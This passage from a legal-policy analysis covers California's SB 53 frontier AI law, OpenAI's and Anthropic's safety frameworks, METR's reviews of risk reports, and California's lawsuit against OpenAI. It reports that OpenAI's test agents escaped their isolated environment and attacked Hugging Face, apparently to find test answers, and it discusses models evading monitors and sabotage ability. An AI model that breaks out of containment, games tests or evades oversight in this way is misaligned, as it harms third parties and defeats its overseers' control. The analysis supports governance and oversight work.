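The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained or started training such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Four are the core of any frontier safety policy: capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of the model against theft, and the review of safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively itself. Five concern how the developer runs the policy,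 such as its use of outside assessors and response to incidents. The tenth is risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

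A developer must review its framework every year but can change it at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments it did under the framework and their results. It can include this report in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

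The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework might be excused for publicly claiming compliance but would still be liable for not complying.

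California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold. The section has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a breach that lasts for months counts once or many times. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

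### A duty to comply with a policy of any quality

SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks and sets few requirements for how adequate those frameworks must be. In that respect, it is weaker than the rules for investment advisers and banks, whose procedures must be reasonably designed.

The SEC could fine Sound Point because its insider trading policy left out the pools of loans it traded. SB 53 has no equivalent test. A developer must describe its capability thresholds and safeguards, but it can set the thresholds as high as it likes and does not have to show that the safeguards work. The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but this appears in the act's opening findings, which impose no duty.

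In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. This slightly overstates the act's weakness. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate those risks, so a document admitting that the company has no protocols might not qualify, though one containing weak protocols probably would.

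Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate can still matter indirectly. A developer that publicly calls its safeguards sufficient while its own staff believe otherwise risks breaking the ban on misleading statements. A developer can also put a standard of adequacy into its own framework, which it must then follow. OpenAI, for example, now promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, though OpenAI itself decides which levels are acceptable.

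SB 53 is stricter in one respect than a rule about reasonable design. If a developer's framework promises a test for every new model, skipping one is a violation, even if the rest of its program is sensible. A court would not face the problem that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD, because the developer has already specified what it must do. But this is true only if the framework is specific, so developers have the same incentive as SFX to promise less.

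### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

The first public dispute under the law concerned one line in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

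In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI was not sure that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

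The Preparedness Framework has a table of the safeguards for each threshold. One entry for High cybersecurity is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale, and it refers to Appendix C.2 for details. Internal deployment means that OpenAI's own staff use the model. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might then disable the software that monitors it.

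Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI had already written in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy.

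The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table, in the column that describes the risk. There OpenAI explains that a model that can get past its technical safeguards could undermine its control of every other risk if the model also had long-range autonomy. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so OpenAI can argue that it doesn't need a safeguard against a risk that cannot arise.

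However, neither the entry nor the definition of High mentions autonomy. Appendix C.2 is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that it has met the requirement, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. That claim would have almost no use if the requirement applied only to autonomous models.

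OpenAI can also point to a second table, which covers abilities that it studies but does not formally track. For long-range autonomy, the table lists a potential response: requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. This could mean that autonomy triggers the duty to report, but it also fits the Midas Project's reading, on which hacking ability triggers the duty by itself and autonomy extends it to models that are High in biology or self-improvement.

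The Midas Project therefore has the better reading, though autonomy matters on both. On its reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously before using it widely without new safeguards, whereas on OpenAI's reading, the company did not have to show anything unless it found that the model could act autonomously.

Showing it would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Fortune that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The other evidence in the system card is mixed:

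- Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attack scenarios.
- OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones when instructed to attempt it. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making. But these were short tasks, so they reveal little about long-range autonomy.

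OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy without a good test for it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards. OpenAI did monitor how staff used the model, but reviewed the activity only afterwards and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

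Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Well before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly unfavorable review of the then-new document, concluded that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. But it also suggested that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger and called the framework unclear on this point. This supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, but not its claim about what the wording meant.

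SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and reading frameworks the same way would discourage developers from writing vague ones. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge may hesitate to penalize a company under a rule with two plausible meanings.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place.

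### The missing risk tiers

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document explains how its practices fit emerging laws. But in the new document itself, OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53.

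That choice may have narrowed OpenAI's legal duties, because the new framework has no counterpart to the clause on misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI broke that clause today, the Attorney General might not be able to treat the breach as a failure to comply with the SB 53 framework, and might have to look for a misleading statement instead.

The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three risk tiers for each category except manipulation. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control.

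That September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards gave a tier in any category.

Nolan and Forlini somewhat overstate what OpenAI had promised. They write that OpenAI committed to assigning a tier in all four categories and to taking different measures at each tier. But the framework has no tiers for manipulation and doesn't list measures by tier, and OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

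OpenAI doesn't promise to publish tiers in the section on reporting either. It says there that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and that at launch it also publishes "details of these assessments" in the system card or elsewhere. Those details could be test scores and some reasoning, without a tier.

The Midas Project has a stronger argument under the statute. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarize the assessments a developer carried out under its framework, along with their results. In its framework, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting residual risk. If it assessed these models for loss of control and published no summary, it probably broke the reporting duty. If it never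 assessed them, it probably broke its own framework. OpenAI might answer that tiers were not practicable for these models, but that would excuse only the missing tier, not a missing assessment. It might also have reported the results somewhere other than the system cards. (All this assumes that each model exceeded the law's computing threshold, since SB 53 covers no others.)

The omission matters less for cyber offense because OpenAI still assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, whose High and Critical thresholds for hacking closely match Tiers 2 and 3. It rated Astra as Critical, so a reader with both documents can work out that the model belongs in Tier 3. The biological thresholds match in the same way. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out, so outsiders have no rating from which to work out a tier. Loss of control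 is also the risk for which they would most want a rating, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that July.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That accounts for the layout of the system cards, but it is a weak legal defense, because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with the framework it designated, even if the company sees it as explaining another document.

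### What officials have done

Neither allegation has led to a reported penalty or court ruling. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. If a court counted each of the three later releases as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for them.

Officials have reacted more strongly to the Hugging Face attack. In an August letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. In November, California sued the company over the attack. Officials in other states cannot enforce SB 53, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its framework can still face claims under those laws.

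### The argument over a light law

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's design as a response to uncertainty. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a detailed law could entrench the wrong rules, while waiting could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about the risks. Governments can then use this evidence to write better laws.

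The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. Even in 2026, OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so legislators writing in 2025 could hardly have prescribed a good one. The law also made developers publish the documents that the Midas Project needed to make its second allegation.

Two people who worked on the report have since joined companies that benefit from light regulation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who served on its advisory group, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is at Anthropic. The report's argument should still be judged on its merits.

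ARI mainly objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. It predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but ARI's description is closer to the text of the act. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it has no program of inspections or audits.

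Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these audits among the provisions that the legislature left out of the later bill, SB 53. SB 53 does require a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but OpenAI meets this requirement by writing that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts.

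The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published documents with one another, but it could not find out whether OpenAI had ever given Astra a loss-of-control tier. Homewood and colleagues propose a reviewer with access to internal records, who could probably settle that question in a day. But the reviewer would struggle to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because that requires a test OpenAI did not have.

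ARI also objects that a company can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. xAI's June 2026 framework no longer contained its earlier limit on lying, and SB 53 gave the state no power to make xAI keep it. The law requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change but sets no standard for that justification.

Uncertainty about AI is a good reason not to write detailed tests into law, but it is a much weaker answer to another of ARI's complaints, that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified. Legislators can require a company to act on its own finding without having their own method of measuring risk.

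The two sides disagree less than this suggests. ARI calls SB 53 "a good first step" and mainly opposes adopting it as the national standard, while the Carnegie report concludes that California should go further than SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. OpenAI now also wants the state to strengthen the law, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

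## Anthropic's two safety policies and the outside review of its risk report

Anthropic wrote a second safety policy for SB 53 in December 2025, five months before OpenAI did. In its original policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make a more powerful model safe enough. Gallagher considers this the strongest promise any developer had made, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

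### From a duty to pause to public goals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it set out the safeguards that each level of model ability would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

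An if-then promise works only if the company notices when its condition is met, and Anthropic relaxed its rules for checking this in October 2024. The first version of its policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that the company would have warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. The second version allowed up to six months between tests, dropped the fixed buffer, and replaced preset tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance and that nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be.

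Anthropic had also broken some of the original rules, and its page about the policy lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the delay, which resembles Larkfield's harmless omission. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking of its own compliance and more flexible rules. The late tests would not have been a breach under the longer testing interval.

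Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

The two lists can differ greatly. One threshold covers models that automate AI research well enough to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and regularly assess its models' behavior. It could do all of this and still have a model that a foreign government can steal.

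Most of the firm promises in version 3.4 concern procedure. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it will hire an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures. This review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic sets out its safety targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

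Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals. One was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing its system with bounties it had run from April to September. A public target with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a promise of acceptable risk, though Anthropic made this comparison itself.

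Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their level of risk reduction. Neither duty applies if even one competitor has such a model but can't make that argument.

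### Karnofsky's account and the critics' reply

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as explaining that Anthropic gave up the old rule because it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while its competitors kept building. He did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls under this pressure.

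His judgment of his own company's decisions is weak evidence that they were sound, but the pressure he describes is plausible. TD Bank stopped adding monitoring rules because each alert cost money to review. A developer that must halt its main business whenever a test is positive has a much stronger reason to prefer tests that come back negative.

Anthropic had a lot of room for judgment, as its own statements show. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so this part of its response did not depend on the finding.

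In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's research threshold, which did not trigger an automatic pause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The announcement fits Karnofsky's theory that a company will admit more when the consequences of admitting it are milder. But AI abilities had also advanced a good deal since February, which could explain the change even if incentives had stayed the same.

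Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". However, Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of the situation it feared, which it wrote had "not yet arisen".

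Gallagher cites two critics who had predicted this, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They argued in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. A promise to pause has little value if the company can withdraw it just before it would have to pause.

Gallagher largely accepts Anthropic's diagnosis. She writes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and she wants independent experts to write standards for every developer. But the competitive argument doesn't fully justify the policy Anthropic adopted. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and made an exception for cases where it had strong evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before it has a duty to delay, so it may continue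 when it is unsure.

### Comparing the binding policy with the voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The Midas Project, where Gallagher works, accuses Anthropic of using that flexibility to put less into its legally binding policy than into its other one. Gallagher writes that the framework defines risk tiers without attaching any binding safeguards to them. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his complaint that the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

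The table compares the two policies. In the right-hand column, the entries on safeguards and internal use are based on Gallagher and Calvin, and the last two entries give SB 53's minimum requirements.

| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, among others |
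| Response to a dangerous ability | A company plan for each threshold, and a duty to delay in two scenarios | Risk tiers without binding safeguards |
| Models used internally | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that one poses significantly more risk than earlier models | No binding provisions |
| Outside review | A check of procedures about once a year, and full review of some risk reports | A description of how the developer uses outside assessors |
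| Changes | Board approval, and publication by the date they take effect | Publication of material changes within 30 days, with a justification |

The charge is correct about what Anthropic has to do. A court could determine whether Anthropic had published an analysis within 30 days, but that deadline is in the voluntary policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin at length. According to Mowshowitz, he defended both the compliance framework and the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reason for having a less demanding document, so by offering it he conceded much of the criticism.

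The binding document is broader in some respects, though. It covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), while the voluntary policy has no threshold for either. It also describes safeguards and how Anthropic would respond to an incident. Even a description has some legal weight, because Anthropic could be liable for materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

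Anthropic gives a sensible reason for keeping two documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific numbers of casualties and dollars, while Anthropic wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most extreme harms. But different definitions don't explain why Anthropic should promise less in the binding document. Gallagher says Anthropic designed that document to be easy to comply with, so an auditor who asked only whether the company had followed it would probably answer yes. Her prediction seems right whether or not Anthropic meant to make compliance easy.

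Making the Responsible Scaling Policy the binding document under SB 53 would not have preserved the pause commitment. The law requires only a published justification for such a change, and Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's claim that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but it would have permitted Anthropic to abandon the pause openly, as the company did. Making the old policy binding would have mattered only if Anthropic had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards while the pause commitment was still in force.

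### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are now the main evidence that outsiders have about whether its safeguards are adequate. It published the second in August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

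Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not do serious harm without detection. Others concern the models' inclinations, such as the claim that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. A third group concerns safeguards, including monitoring that would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe.

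METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

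METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

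These findings are consistent, because a conclusion can be correct even if the method behind it is poor. Suppose that five of 100 AI models are dangerous, and that a reviewer calls every model safe without examining any of them. She is right 95% of the time, but her approval provides no information, since a model she approves still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A second reviewer uses tests that flag four of the five dangerous models and no safe ones. She approves the other 96, one of which is dangerous, so a model she approves has about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

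Now suppose that 30 of the next 100 models are dangerous. The first reviewer is wrong about all 30. If the second reviewer's tests still catch four in five, she is wrong about six of them. Anthropic did far more than the first reviewer, but METR doubted whether the company's methods would catch a dangerous model, and being right about weak models does little to resolve that doubt. Limited ability also provides less protection as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in its report's limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

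Anthropic had already found a defect of this kind in its own protections. According to ai.rud.is, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively raised an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anyone who used the original rating was therefore relying on filters with a gap that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

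In an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from models that automate research. METR returned to the subject in November with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

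With greater access, METR could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. But other experts can't check how METR reached those conclusions, so they have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

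An unfavorable review also has no automatic consequence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has found to be past the automated research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, asks for one. Anthropic's own finding about a model can therefore determine whether the company must get an outside review. This creates a milder form of the incentive Karnofsky described.

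### The six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

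No published rule is known to have required it. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it met the automated research threshold, but its plan for that threshold does not include a pause. Its duty to delay when it is in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably did not have that evidence. The other duty applies only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors have their risks under control, and Amodei did not claim to have it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary. Anthropic had also clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it.

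The delay complicates both sides of the argument over the old promise. Anthropic slowed down without any assurance that its rivals would, although it had said it could not promise to do that. But six weeks is a limited sacrifice compared with a pause that lasts until the safeguards are ready. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

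Amodei also wants lawmakers to apply a rule close to Anthropic's original one to all AI developers. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is consistent with the company's view that a pause works only if it also binds competitors.

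Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next model, according to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes. The passage specifies a minimum delay of six weeks but no test that Anthropic must pass before training begins. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether the company waited that long, but they will need other evidence to tell whether it met the higher standard.

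## California's lawsuit over the attack by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's testing came under scrutiny after an incident, whereas no incident had forced Anthropic to delay its training run. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models by running them as agents, which are programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access to it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

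Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. It also said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

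### An incident below SB 53's reporting threshold

Under SB 53, the developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
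- A catastrophic risk, in the act's narrow sense, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below this threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but they had not physically hurt anyone. Whether the clause on deception applied is less clear, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking, not to provoke its models into deceiving it. But officials would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just escaping, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

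SB 53 is mostly a process standard, but its reporting rule depends largely on outcomes. A developer can therefore have a serious failure of control without having to report it to the state, because nobody happened to be injured.

The threshold limits only the duty to report. OpenAI had to comply with its own framework whether or not anyone was hurt, but the framework it had designated in May lacked the older document's clause on misalignment safeguards.

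State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. According to Pho, Wiener considers settling for the narrower law a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. Safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The bill would probably have covered the attack, though OpenAI could have disputed this because an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of very severe harm.

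OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, The Next Web reported. Any amendment would come too late to apply to the July attack, and the state turned to much older laws.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and resembles the provision the FTC used against LabMD. The public nuisance part of the Civil Code lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares.

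California makes three arguments under the Unfair Competition Law and apparently did not plead SB 53. Neither the caption nor the list of alleged violations that Vinyas (2026) compiled from the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* mentions SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI acted fraudulently, both by misleading the public about safety and because its agents got into other people's systems by deceptive means. It also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

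The argument about deceptive agents is the most novel, because it treats deception by software as OpenAI's own, although OpenAI says it did not direct the software. The unfairness argument is more familiar and is, in effect, that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. As in LabMD, it will be difficult for a court to say how much would have been enough.

California courts require a public nuisance to involve a substantial and unreasonable interference. Vinyas identifies two such interferences in the complaint: the break-ins obstructed the owners' use of their property, and OpenAI's continuing practices endanger people and businesses in California that have internet-connected devices. The second would apply even to people whom no agent has attacked.

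Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits had used the Unfair Competition Law in the same way against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property through the practice they complain about, but the Attorney General can sue without showing that anyone did.

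### What each allegation would prove

The allegations in the state's complaint concern four questions: adequacy, adherence, harm, and whether the company told the truth. A judge could have asked the first three about Larkfield.

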